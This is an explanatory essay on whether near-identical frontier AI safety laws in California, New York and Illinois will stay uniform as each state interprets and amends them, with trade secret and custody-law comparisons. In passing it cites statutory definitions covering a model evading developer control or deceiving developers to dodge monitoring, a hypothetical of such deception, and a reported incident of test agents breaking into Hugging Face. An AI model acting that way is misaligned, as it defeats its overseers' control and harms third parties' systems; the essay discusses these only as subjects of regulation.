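# Can identical state frontier AI safety laws stay uniform once different states enforce them?

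## The three state frontier AI laws and why each state interprets its own

A frontier AI safety law requires the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, publish and follow their plans, and report serious incidents to the government. Three American states have enacted one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA, or SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA, or SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's framework and audit duties don't start until 2028. Congress has not enacted an equivalent.

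Long passages of the three laws match word for word, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a single "core regulatory template". But each state has its own attorney general, agency and courts, and none of them is obliged to interpret a shared phrase as its counterparts in other states do.

### What the three laws have in common

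The laws cover developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

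The duties all concern "catastrophic risk". The TFAIA, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the AISMA, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define it in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list:

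- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm that the model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

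A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it judges a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

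Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains mostly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators took part.

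Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency. The term covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days to report, and the other two states give them 72 hours.

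The laws have each company write its own rules instead of setting a safety standard in the ordinary sense. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, for failing to publish or report, or for making materially false statements about the rules. A judge in a framework case will therefore have to interpret both the statute and the company's framework, and the framework could be the same document in all three states.

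### How one text reached three states

The template is a scaled-back successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would also have required annual independent audits and a means of shutting a model down completely, with penalties that rose with the cost of the computing. Newsom asked for an approach based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and convened a group of experts to propose one. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency.

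SB 53 followed the report, and legislators then narrowed it further. According to the committee, they dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation who the law covers. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states.

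By then New York's legislature had passed a rather different bill. The June 2025 bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the substance of the first version with a new article.

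The copying went deep. California's legislative findings open by declaring that the state leads the world in AI through companies large and small and its "remarkable public and private universities". New York's findings make the same boast in the same words, and they keep California's hope for advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention". (Some summaries still attach figures from the older bill to the New York law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give it a $100 million computing-cost test and a 100-person casualty threshold. The amended text has neither.)

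Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reported that the law followed those in California and New York and supported a push for a state-led national framework. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026, proposed a public computing cluster named ILCompute, after the CalCompute project in SB 53.

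Illinois also took some provisions from New York, including at least one with a drafting error. Both laws penalise a person who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. Neither law defines "large frontier model", though both define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The term most likely means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a sensible court would probably read it that way. But courts in New York and Illinois would have to reach that reading separately.

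More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those with a similar structure.

### How a statute acquires a meaning

All three laws, in nearly identical language, require a large frontier developer to justify a "material modification" of its framework. Suppose a developer that used to have three outside teams test each model before release rewrites its framework to require only one. It posts the new version without a justification because its lawyers consider the change routine. Whether it has broken the law depends on whether the change counts as material.

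The company's lawyers decide first what counts as a "material modification," and in most cases nobody will ever check their reading. An agency may interpret the term next. New York has set up an office inside its Department of Financial Services with authority to adopt rules implementing the whole Act, so that office could define the term in a regulation. A valid regulation would bind companies, though a court could strike it down if it strayed from the statute. California gave its Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to designate federal reporting standards that companies may meet instead of the state's own. If that office published a view on material modifications, it would be guidance that could help companies avoid trouble and that a court might weigh, but it would not have the force of law.

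The attorney general may then open an investigation or sue. Many such disputes end in a settlement. The company pays, publishes the missing justification and perhaps promises to consult the state about future changes, often without admitting wrongdoing. When a case settles this way, no judge decides what "material" means. The agreement binds only the company that signed it, but lawyers for every other developer will still read it closely.

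If the company goes to court, a trial judge decides the case. That ruling binds the parties, but other judges need not follow it. An appeal produces a precedent that lower courts must follow, and a further appeal may reach the state's highest court, whose interpretation binds every court in the state. High courts choose most of the civil cases they hear, so a ruling from one can take years or never come.

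| State | Agency for incident reports | Trial court | Intermediate court | Highest court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Superior Court | Court of Appeal | Supreme Court of California |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Supreme Court | Appellate Division | Court of Appeals |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (with the attorney general) | Circuit Court | Appellate Court | Supreme Court of Illinois |

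(New York's names mislead outsiders: its Supreme Court is a trial court.)

Few cases under the frontier AI laws are likely to follow this route. Only an attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and none of the three laws lets members of the public sue over a defective framework or a late incident report. A company could still challenge a New York regulation in court, and a California employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under the TFAIA's whistleblower provisions. That employee's case might well depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. But because only a few officials can enforce these laws, and only against a few companies, they will not produce the thousands of decisions that settle the meaning of a contract or sales statute. In the early years, guidance and settlements will probably do more than judgments to establish what the statutory language requires.

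### Why no court can reconcile the states

The United States has no general court of appeal for state law. The US Supreme Court can review a decision of a state's highest court on a federal question, such as whether a statute violates the Constitution, but since *Murdock v. City of Memphis* (1875) it has accepted the state court's interpretation of the state's own statutes. Lower federal courts often hear disputes that depend on state law, but *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) requires them to apply that law as the state's highest court has interpreted it. If that court has not ruled on a question, they try to predict how it would rule, and it can later rule differently.

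The Supreme Court of California could hold that the company's cut from three outside testing teams to one is a material change, while the New York Court of Appeals, reading the same words, holds that it is not. Both rulings would be authoritative, because each state's highest court has the final say on what its own state's statute means. The company could not appeal on the ground that the rulings conflict. A federal court could invalidate one of the laws, or find that federal law preempts (displaces) it, but could not order New York to adopt California's reading. Either state's legislature could amend its statute to match the other state's case law, and Congress could replace both laws with a federal one.

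A decision of the Supreme Court of California is binding authority for every lower court in California but only persuasive authority in New York, where a judge may follow, distinguish or ignore it. It can still matter a good deal in New York. When the two states' laws use identical words and the California court has already interpreted them in a careful opinion, that opinion is an obvious one for a party to cite.

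### Uniform acts, model acts and copied statutes

States have long wanted matching laws, and the Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, drafts them. The states appoint its more than 300 members, who are lawyers, judges and law professors, and its best-known product is the Uniform Commercial Code. A study committee first recommends whether a draft is worth attempting. A drafting committee, made up of commissioners from several states and a reporter, usually a law professor, then prepares the text. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*, this committee typically meets three times a year for at least two years, in public, with interested groups taking part as observers, and the commissioners debate the draft line by line at their annual meeting. They then vote by state, and an act needs at least twenty states in favour, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New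 ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).

The Uniform Law Commission classifies its acts by how important uniformity is. According to its *What is a Uniform Act?*, an act is "uniform" if uniformity is a principal objective and there is good reason to expect many states to enact it. The Commission's *What is a Model Act?* calls an act a "model" act if it can achieve most of its purpose even where states adopt only parts of it. According to APHSA's *Comparison Uniform Law Interstate Compact* (2024), legislatures may still change a uniform act as they please, and even identical enactment by every state creates no contract between them.

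The Commission drafted none of the three frontier AI laws. Its closest study project in spring 2026 concerned state governments' own use of AI. That project's committee dates from 2023, and its charge, which the trade association CDIA reproduces, covers matters such as procurement, audits and bias. The four acts that the Commission approved in July 2026 do not concern AI either. They deal with trusts and estates, Indian child welfare, occupational licences and transfers to minors, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

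So the TFAIA, the RAISE Act and the AISMA are copied statutes. One state wrote a law, and the others took its wording without any common drafting body. Copying is fast, with little more than nine months between Newsom's signature and Pritzker's, less than half the time the Commission normally allows for drafting alone. But the three states have no shared drafters' commentary on what "material modification" was supposed to cover, and no institution is responsible for noticing when the states begin to diverge.

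### Three meanings of "uniform"

In the summer of 2026, lawyers were already describing the three laws in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine called them "substantially harmonized" and saw them as a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues saw them as adding to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible because "uniform" can refer to the text of the laws, to how officials and courts interpret it, or to what a company must do in practice.

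State laws can be uniform in their text, their interpretation or their practical effect without being uniform in all three. The two high courts in the example above interpreted the same text differently. The deadlines for reporting an incident differ, but a company that reports everything within 72 hours meets both and in practice follows a single rule. Even if the courts agreed completely, companies might not be treated equally, since one attorney general may pursue a violation that another lets pass. A company that follows the strictest reading everywhere may hardly notice that the courts disagree, although it will pay to comply with that reading in states that don't require it.

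*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, quotes a statement about the signing that promised "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The wording of the laws mostly fulfills that promise. It is still unclear whether officials and judges in the three states will interpret that wording the same way, and how much a company's actual obligations depend on whether they do.

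## Differences in the statutory text at enactment and after amendment

The three laws share most of their definitions but differ on much else. The table below compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *A. 9449* (the Assembly version of the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act), and the final text of Illinois's SB 315.

| | California (TFAIA) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AISMA) |
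|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred | 72 hours from having enough facts to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
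| Administering agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Main penalties (large frontier developers only) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Registration and ownership disclosure | None | Every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file | Every year; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
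| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Private suits | Only by employees, over retaliation | Expressly none | Expressly none under the Act itself |

### Differences in the wording

The incident deadlines are further apart than the table suggests because they start running at different moments. Suppose a company finds logs suggesting that a model deceived its engineers to get around monitoring, then takes ten days to confirm it. If the logs alone support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the report is due in Illinois by day 3. In California, if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, the report is due on day 25. A cautious company wouldn't rely on that reading, since a court could decide that it discovered the incident when it found the logs. New York's law joins two starting points with "or" and leaves open which one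 controls when they fall on different days. Illinois kept only the second, which is based on reasonable belief.

The framework duty differs by a few words. New York requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten required topics, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the detail requirement among the law's improvements on California's. A two-sentence description of outside testing might therefore satisfy California but fall short in New York. A New York court could treat "in detail" as emphasis, but a lawyer for the state would reply that legislators who add two words to a borrowed sentence presumably intend them to have legal effect.

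Illinois changed two definitions. In California and New York, a company that has started training a model is a frontier developer if it "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois dropped the reference to intention, so a company one month into a run that will cross the threshold in its third month could argue that the Illinois law does not cover it yet. Illinois also narrowed the definition of "deploy", the act that triggers the transparency report. Under all three laws, giving an outsider a model primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Illinois adds "researching" to those exempt purposes, so a company that lends an unreleased model to a university laboratory might owe a transparency report in California but not in Illinois.

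New York also limited the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempted universities there that are doing academic research. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that the territorial limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. If so, a federal court could strike down California's law and uphold New York's, even though they impose nearly the same duties.

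The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws start with nearly identical text but then differ. A California employee who sues over retaliation can ask for an immediate court order and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois left out these provisions, but it amended its general Whistleblower Act, which lets employees sue, to protect anyone who reports a violation of the AISMA in good faith. California's whistleblower section also has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foundation models of any size made by a frontier developer. An Illinois employee who warns about a smaller model would have to rely on the general Act.

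The Illinois law also cites the wrong section when it exempts employee reports from public disclosure. The exemption covers reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this.

Illinois's largest addition is an annual audit, which California had dropped from SB 53 and Illinois revived with an earlier start date. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency rules and describe any material deviations. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials in California and New York can read these reports, so an auditor's view of what counts as a "material modification" may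 influence them well before any judge has considered the phrase.

### States that take only part of the template

Connecticut's SB 5 enacts one piece of the template, whistleblower protections comparable to California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to a client alert on the Illinois law by Wilson Sonsini (2026). The ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026, and companies must set up anonymous reporting channels by January 1, 2027. The alert does not describe a Connecticut framework or incident-reporting duty. Connecticut courts may still have to define "catastrophic risk" in a dispute between an employee and an employer.

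The similar proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts were still bills in July 2026. Their legislatures can copy California's text, copy the version from one of the two states that revised it, or choose provisions from all three.

### How closely states copy uniform acts

Legislatures also change texts that the Uniform Law Commission has asked them to enact unchanged. The Commission approved its Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1979, and the three states with frontier AI laws each treated it differently. Under the Commission's text, information is not a trade secret if others could readily ascertain it by proper means. California left those words out of its definition when it enacted the act in 1984. Later that decade, Illinois enacted a version that gave owners five years to sue instead of the Commission's proposed three. New York never enacted the act. When the Commission amended the act in 1985,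 California kept wording from the 1979 version.

Every state except Louisiana has enacted the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code, but many of the Commission's other acts are law in only a handful of states. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996), Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi compared how many states had adopted each of the Commission's proposals with how valuable uniformity was on that subject. Uniformity is more valuable when the same kind of transaction regularly crosses state lines, and less valuable when local conditions differ or states can still learn from experiment. They found that the Commission had proposed uniform acts on many subjects where uniformity had little value, but that states tended to adopt the ones where it had more. This suggests that low adoption often reflects a sensible choice by legislatures.

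By that reasoning, states should pass matching frontier AI laws, since a model released online reaches every state at once and the same few companies must comply everywhere. But states also have a strong reason to experiment, because nobody yet knows which safety rules work. A count of adoptions shows little about how closely states copied the text. California and Illinois both count as adopters of the trade secrets act, although their versions differ.

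*Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (1996), by the same two scholars, is closer to the AI case. It concerns limited liability companies, a form of business that spread from state to state for years before the Commission offered a uniform act. Kobayashi and Ribstein found that the states' statutes still tended to converge on the provisions where uniformity was most useful. That is encouraging for copied statutes, but states had a reason to offer familiar terms because a business can choose which state's law to form under. Frontier developers can't choose their safety law this way, since incorporating in Nevada doesn't exempt them from California's.

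Matching text would not be enough to keep state laws uniform. Sharon Sandeen, a scholar of trade secret law, argues in *The Myth of Uniformity in IP Laws* (2017) that even federal intellectual property statutes, which have a single text for the whole country, do not produce uniform law. She identifies differences in enacted wording as only one cause. Courts also interpret the same words differently, as they have in trade secret cases, and use other law to fill gaps in a statute. Identical amendments could fix only the differences in wording.

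### Separate reviews and new regulations

Each of the three AI laws sets its own schedule for review. Under section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Among other things, it must consider federal and international thresholds and how easily an outsider could verify that the law covers a particular company. The department can only advise, so any change needs a new statute. New York's office must include any recommended updates in an annual report that begins on January 1, 2028. Illinois's agency has until January 1, 2029 to issue its first report. None of these provisions requires the reviewers to consider what the other states are doing.

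A change to one definition would affect every provision that uses the defined term. If California raised its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would stop being a frontier model in California but remain one in New York and Illinois. Its developer might then no longer have to publish a transparency report or report incidents for that model under California's law, even though the sections imposing those duties would still match New York's almost word for word. California's definition of catastrophic risk would also cover fewer models, because it refers to frontier models.

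New York's requirements can also grow without a vote in its legislature. The codified section on the office's powers, *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Legislature, 2026), allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information from after an incident and the delivery of frontier AI frameworks to the office. Illinois's agency can decide what a company must put in its disclosure statement, but the AISMA contains no comparable general power to make rules. New York could therefore require a detailed follow-up report on an incident while California and Illinois require only the short statement that all three statutes describe.

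### Amendments already proposed

By autumn 2026, officials in both California and New York wanted to change their laws, partly in response to a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Governor Newsom acted first in California, ordering a panel of experts in September to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff but not yet requiring either, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The panel's recommendations, released on November 18, would cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require independent auditors to test models, set baseline safety and security standards, and let the state shut down AI agents in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue"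 AI* (2026). They also include a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, according to a policy director quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

California now has the slowest of the three deadlines, and the change would make it the fastest, so the statutes would still not match.

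In New York, Governor Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports the remark, which was a possibility and not yet a bill. Legislators went further at the end of October, when State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second version of the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions:

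- it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing models over three years;
- those companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, and within 72 hours on significant increases in a model's risk;
- examiners licensed by the state would assess the companies' safety practices;
- the state's AI office could limit the computing power that a company uses for training or automated research, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

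The spending test is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not released a product. A laboratory with $2 billion in spending and almost no revenue would be a covered developer under the New York bill, but it would not be a large frontier developer in California or Illinois, where it would have no duty to publish a framework.

The California and New York plans may share only a broad outline. Both include independent checks, and Illinois already requires an audit. But an auditor that a company hires under Illinois law would not necessarily hold a New York licence, and California might want its auditors to test the models themselves, whereas the Illinois audit mainly checks whether the company has complied with its duties. The emergency powers also differ. Newsom's panel described several layers of intervention, while the New York bill relies on court orders and limits on computing power.

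Neither plan is law, and either could be narrowed before enactment, as SB 53 and the first RAISE Act were. New York's bill will lapse when the legislative session ends at the end of 2026, unless it passes first or its sponsors reintroduce it. Hochul seems likely to return to the subject either way, since she has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). If California and New York both amend their laws and Illinois does not, Illinois will be left with a template that the other two no longer follow.

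### Why updating many states together is hard

The Uniform Commercial Code has a permanent drafting organization, but its sponsors still failed to update its most famous article, Article 2, which governs sales of goods. Most states enacted Article 2 in the 1960s, and by the late 1980s it looked outdated. The Uniform Law Commission and its partner on the Code, the American Law Institute (a private body of judges, lawyers and academics), began work on a revision.

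The project took more than a decade. Businesses, consumer advocates and the drafters disagreed about standard-form contracts and about whether the article should cover software. In 1999 the Commission's leaders pulled back a nearly finished draft, and Richard Speidel, the law professor who had led the drafting, resigned. A new committee wrote a more modest set of amendments, which both organizations had approved by 2003. No state enacted the package. In 2011 the sponsors withdrew it, and the old Article 2 remained the official text.

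The changes failed partly because powerful industries opposed them and few people were eager for them. Uniformity also discouraged change. The first state to adopt the amendment would have given up a text shared with nearly every other state, and decades of decisions interpreting it, for one that no other state had. If the others never followed, the law would have become less uniform. Each state therefore had reason to wait for the rest, which is largely why the existing text survived.

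The Uniform Law Commission's 1998 revision of Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs loans secured by personal property, was in force in every state by early 2002. Lenders wanted the revision, and the drafters set a common effective date of July 1, 2001, so that a state could enact the revision early without spending years alone under the new rules.

Frontier AI legislators are in nearly the opposite position from the sponsors of Article 2. Their amendments would unsettle little case law and create differences with only two other states, and alarming incidents give them a reason to act quickly. This makes amendment much easier but also removes the caution that kept the sales statutes aligned. California's recommendations came from a governor's panel and New York's bill from two legislators, and neither state has to wait for the other or choose the same start date.

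## How courts in different states come to read the same words differently

Courts in different states can come to read identical statutes differently even when no legislature amends them. This usually starts with a dispute that the text does not settle. To decide the case, the judge turns to her own state's earlier decisions, its related statutes, and the policies that its legislature and courts have long favoured. Once an appellate court approves her answer, it binds judges in her state but nowhere else. When the same dispute arises in another state, the judge there starts again with that state's decisions and policies.

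Two judges can each read identical wording in a careful, conventional way and still leave their states with different law. The US Supreme Court warned of this in 1916, in a case on the Uniform Warehouse Receipts Act that Bennardo quotes in *The Third Precedent* (2017). If each state followed its local views, the Court said, courts would build on the uniform text "separate legal structures as distinct as were the former varying laws".

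### Inevitable disclosure in Illinois and California

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act lets a court forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation" of a trade secret, and both Illinois and California enacted those words. Misappropriation means, roughly, acquiring a secret improperly, or using or disclosing it without consent. Suppose a senior manager leaves for a direct competitor, takes no documents and promises to keep quiet, but can't forget what she knows about her old employer's prices. The act leaves open whether taking the new job is itself threatened misappropriation. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a judge can find that it is, and may then keep her out of the job.

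A federal court answered the question for Illinois in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's California business unit, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, the owner of Gatorade, in November 1994 while telling his superiors that he was still deciding. PepsiCo sued about a week later. It argued that Redmond knew its pricing, its annual operating plan and its "attack plans" for particular markets, and could not help drawing on them when he made decisions for Gatorade. It did not accuse Quaker of stealing a formula or a list of distributors. The trial judge barred Redmond from the job through May 1995, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, upheld the order.

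The appeals court had to apply Illinois law. In the opinion, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) republishes, Judge Flaum wrote that "there is little law in Illinois or in this circuit" on what counts as threatened or inevitable misappropriation. He found two earlier decisions, both from federal courts, and the employer had lost both times. One predated the Illinois act, but Flaum reasoned that the act had mostly written down the older common law, so that decision still showed what the new words meant. The judges in both cases had suggested that an employer might win with stronger evidence that a former employee would inevitably use its secrets. Flaum compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the opposing team, "playbook in hand", before the big game. He concluded that the company had such evidence.

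Edelstein (1996), in *Inevitable Disclosure of Trade Secrets*, called this the first Illinois case to successfully treat inevitable disclosure as threatened misappropriation. The Appellate Court of Illinois was free to reject the federal court's reading but adopted it in 2000, as Justice Cavanagh (2019) recounted in a later case.

The California dispute had very similar facts. Douglas Whyte was a vice-president at the lock maker Schlage and handled its sales to The Home Depot, which accounted for 38 percent of the company's business. In June 2000 he accepted nearly the same job at a fierce competitor, Kwikset. Two days later, before resigning, he attended Schlage's confidential meetings with The Home Depot. Schlage's parent company first asked a Colorado court to stop him on a theory of inevitable disclosure, and the court refused. Whyte then sued in California to establish that he was free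 to work for Kwikset.

In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), Justice Fybel quoted the same phrase, "actual or threatened misappropriation", from California's Civil Code. He conceded that he could not distinguish the facts from PepsiCo's and that most courts to consider the inevitable disclosure doctrine had adopted some form of it. He still rejected it completely, because section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code generally prohibits agreements not to compete and, in his view, the doctrine would impose one by court order.

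Fybel didn't think California's policy of letting employees move freely was enough on its own, since the state also protects trade secrets. His main objection was about timing. An employee signs a confidentiality agreement, and years later a judge turns it into a ban on working for a competitor, which the employee never agreed to and the employer never paid for.

That objection would also have applied to Redmond's case, because PepsiCo relied on a confidentiality agreement rather than a promise not to compete. Flaum acknowledged that trade secret law should not stop people from earning a living. But Illinois courts enforced reasonable agreements not to compete, and they accepted protecting trade secrets as a good reason for them. An order that kept Redmond out of a job for under six months was therefore a fairly ordinary remedy in Illinois, although it would have undercut a statute in California.

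(The Uniform Law Commission's text of the trade secrets act directs courts to keep the law uniform among the states that enact it. Neither opinion mentions this.)

Ignoring California's answer soon became expensive. In *FLIR Sys., Inc. v. Parrish* (2009), as the law firm Proskauer's note describes, FLIR sued two officers of an infrared technology company it had bought for $185 million, because they planned to start their own business. FLIR lost, and the Court of Appeal upheld an order that it pay the men's legal fees, partly because it had relied on a theory that California courts had already rejected.

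New York never enacted the uniform act, but Fybel could cite two federal decisions, from 1999 and 2000, in which judges there had refused to apply the doctrine. On this question California was closer to New York, which had not enacted the act, than to Illinois, which had the same text as California. The federal trade secrets statute that Congress passed in 2016 also covers "actual or threatened misappropriation", but it leaves room for the disagreement by forbidding judges to issue orders that conflict with state laws protecting the freedom to work.

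### The custody acts of 1968 and 1997

In the trade secrets cases, a company could at least learn each state's rule and obey it there. Conflicting readings do more damage when two states claim control over the same thing, as they did in child custody cases.

Before 1968, a state court could decide a child's custody simply because the child was in the state, and courts freely changed one another's orders. A parent who expected to lose in one state had a reason to take the child to another. The Uniform Child Custody Jurisdiction Act of 1968 set out when a court could act and required courts to enforce other states' orders. Every state enacted it. According to the prefatory note to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Child Custody Jurisdiction and Enforcement Act* (1997), which replaced it, the 1968 act still failed in many cases because some states had altered the text and almost thirty years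 of litigation had produced inconsistent interpretations.

The 1968 act gave courts four grounds for taking a case and did not rank them. Two of these were that the state was the child's "home state", where the child had lived for at least six months, and that the child had a "significant connection" with the state. Suppose a couple divorces in Ohio, a court there awards custody, and the mother moves to Oregon with her daughter. A year later, Oregon is the girl's home state, but her father, other relatives and the court file are still in Ohio.

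Some courts held that the original state could keep changing its custody order until the last parent had left, while others held that its power ended once the child had a new home state. If Ohio's judges took the first view and Oregon's the second, each state could issue an order that was valid under its own reading. *Nuts and Bolts of the PKPA*, a 1993 legal article, reports a number of cases in which each of two states decided that it alone had authority over the same child.

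The consequences could be severe. A bulletin from the Justice Department's Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP, 2001) describes a California father who relied on a California custody order to take his children back from Louisiana. Louisiana charged him with kidnapping, and the US Supreme Court refused to block his extradition.

In 1980 Congress passed the Parental Kidnapping Prevention Act, which required every state to honour custody orders that met federal criteria. It gave priority to the home state and let the original state keep exclusive control while a parent or the child still lived there, provided that its own law also gave it jurisdiction. *Nuts and Bolts of the Pkpa* argues that a federal text leads state judges toward the same reading, because they know that a split over federal law counts as a problem. But the federal act depended partly on the state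 acts it was meant to reconcile, and OJJDP found that many lawyers and judges ignored it or didn't realize how it affected their cases. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Thompson v. Thompson* (1988) that a parent with two conflicting orders could not ask a federal trial court to choose between them.

The 1997 act took on the disputed points one by one.

| Disputed point | Under the 1968 act | Under the 1997 act |
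|---|---|---|
| Which state decides first | The home state or one with a significant connection, with no ranking | The home state has priority |
| How long the original state controls its order | Until the last parent leaves, or only until the child has a new home state | Generally until the child and both parents have left |
| How long an emergency order lasts | Courts disagreed on whether it had to be temporary | It must be temporary |
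| Which proceedings the act covers | Courts disagreed about neglect, guardianship and domestic violence cases, among others | Nearly all that can involve custody, except adoption |
| Whether the child's "best interests" affect jurisdiction | The phrase appears in the jurisdiction rules, which gave parents an opening to argue the merits | The drafters removed the phrase |

All but one of the states have enacted the replacement, according to a summary by the law firm Ulmer Law, *Uniform Child Custody Jurisdiction and Enforcement Act*. The replacement very likely reduced conflict. In the example above, an Oregon judge would find it very hard to claim the case while the father remained in Ohio, unless Ohio gave it up. But this judgment rests on the act's design, and a count of conflicting orders before and after 1997 would be much better evidence. OJJDP wrote when only about half the states had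 enacted it, so it could describe only what the act should achieve.

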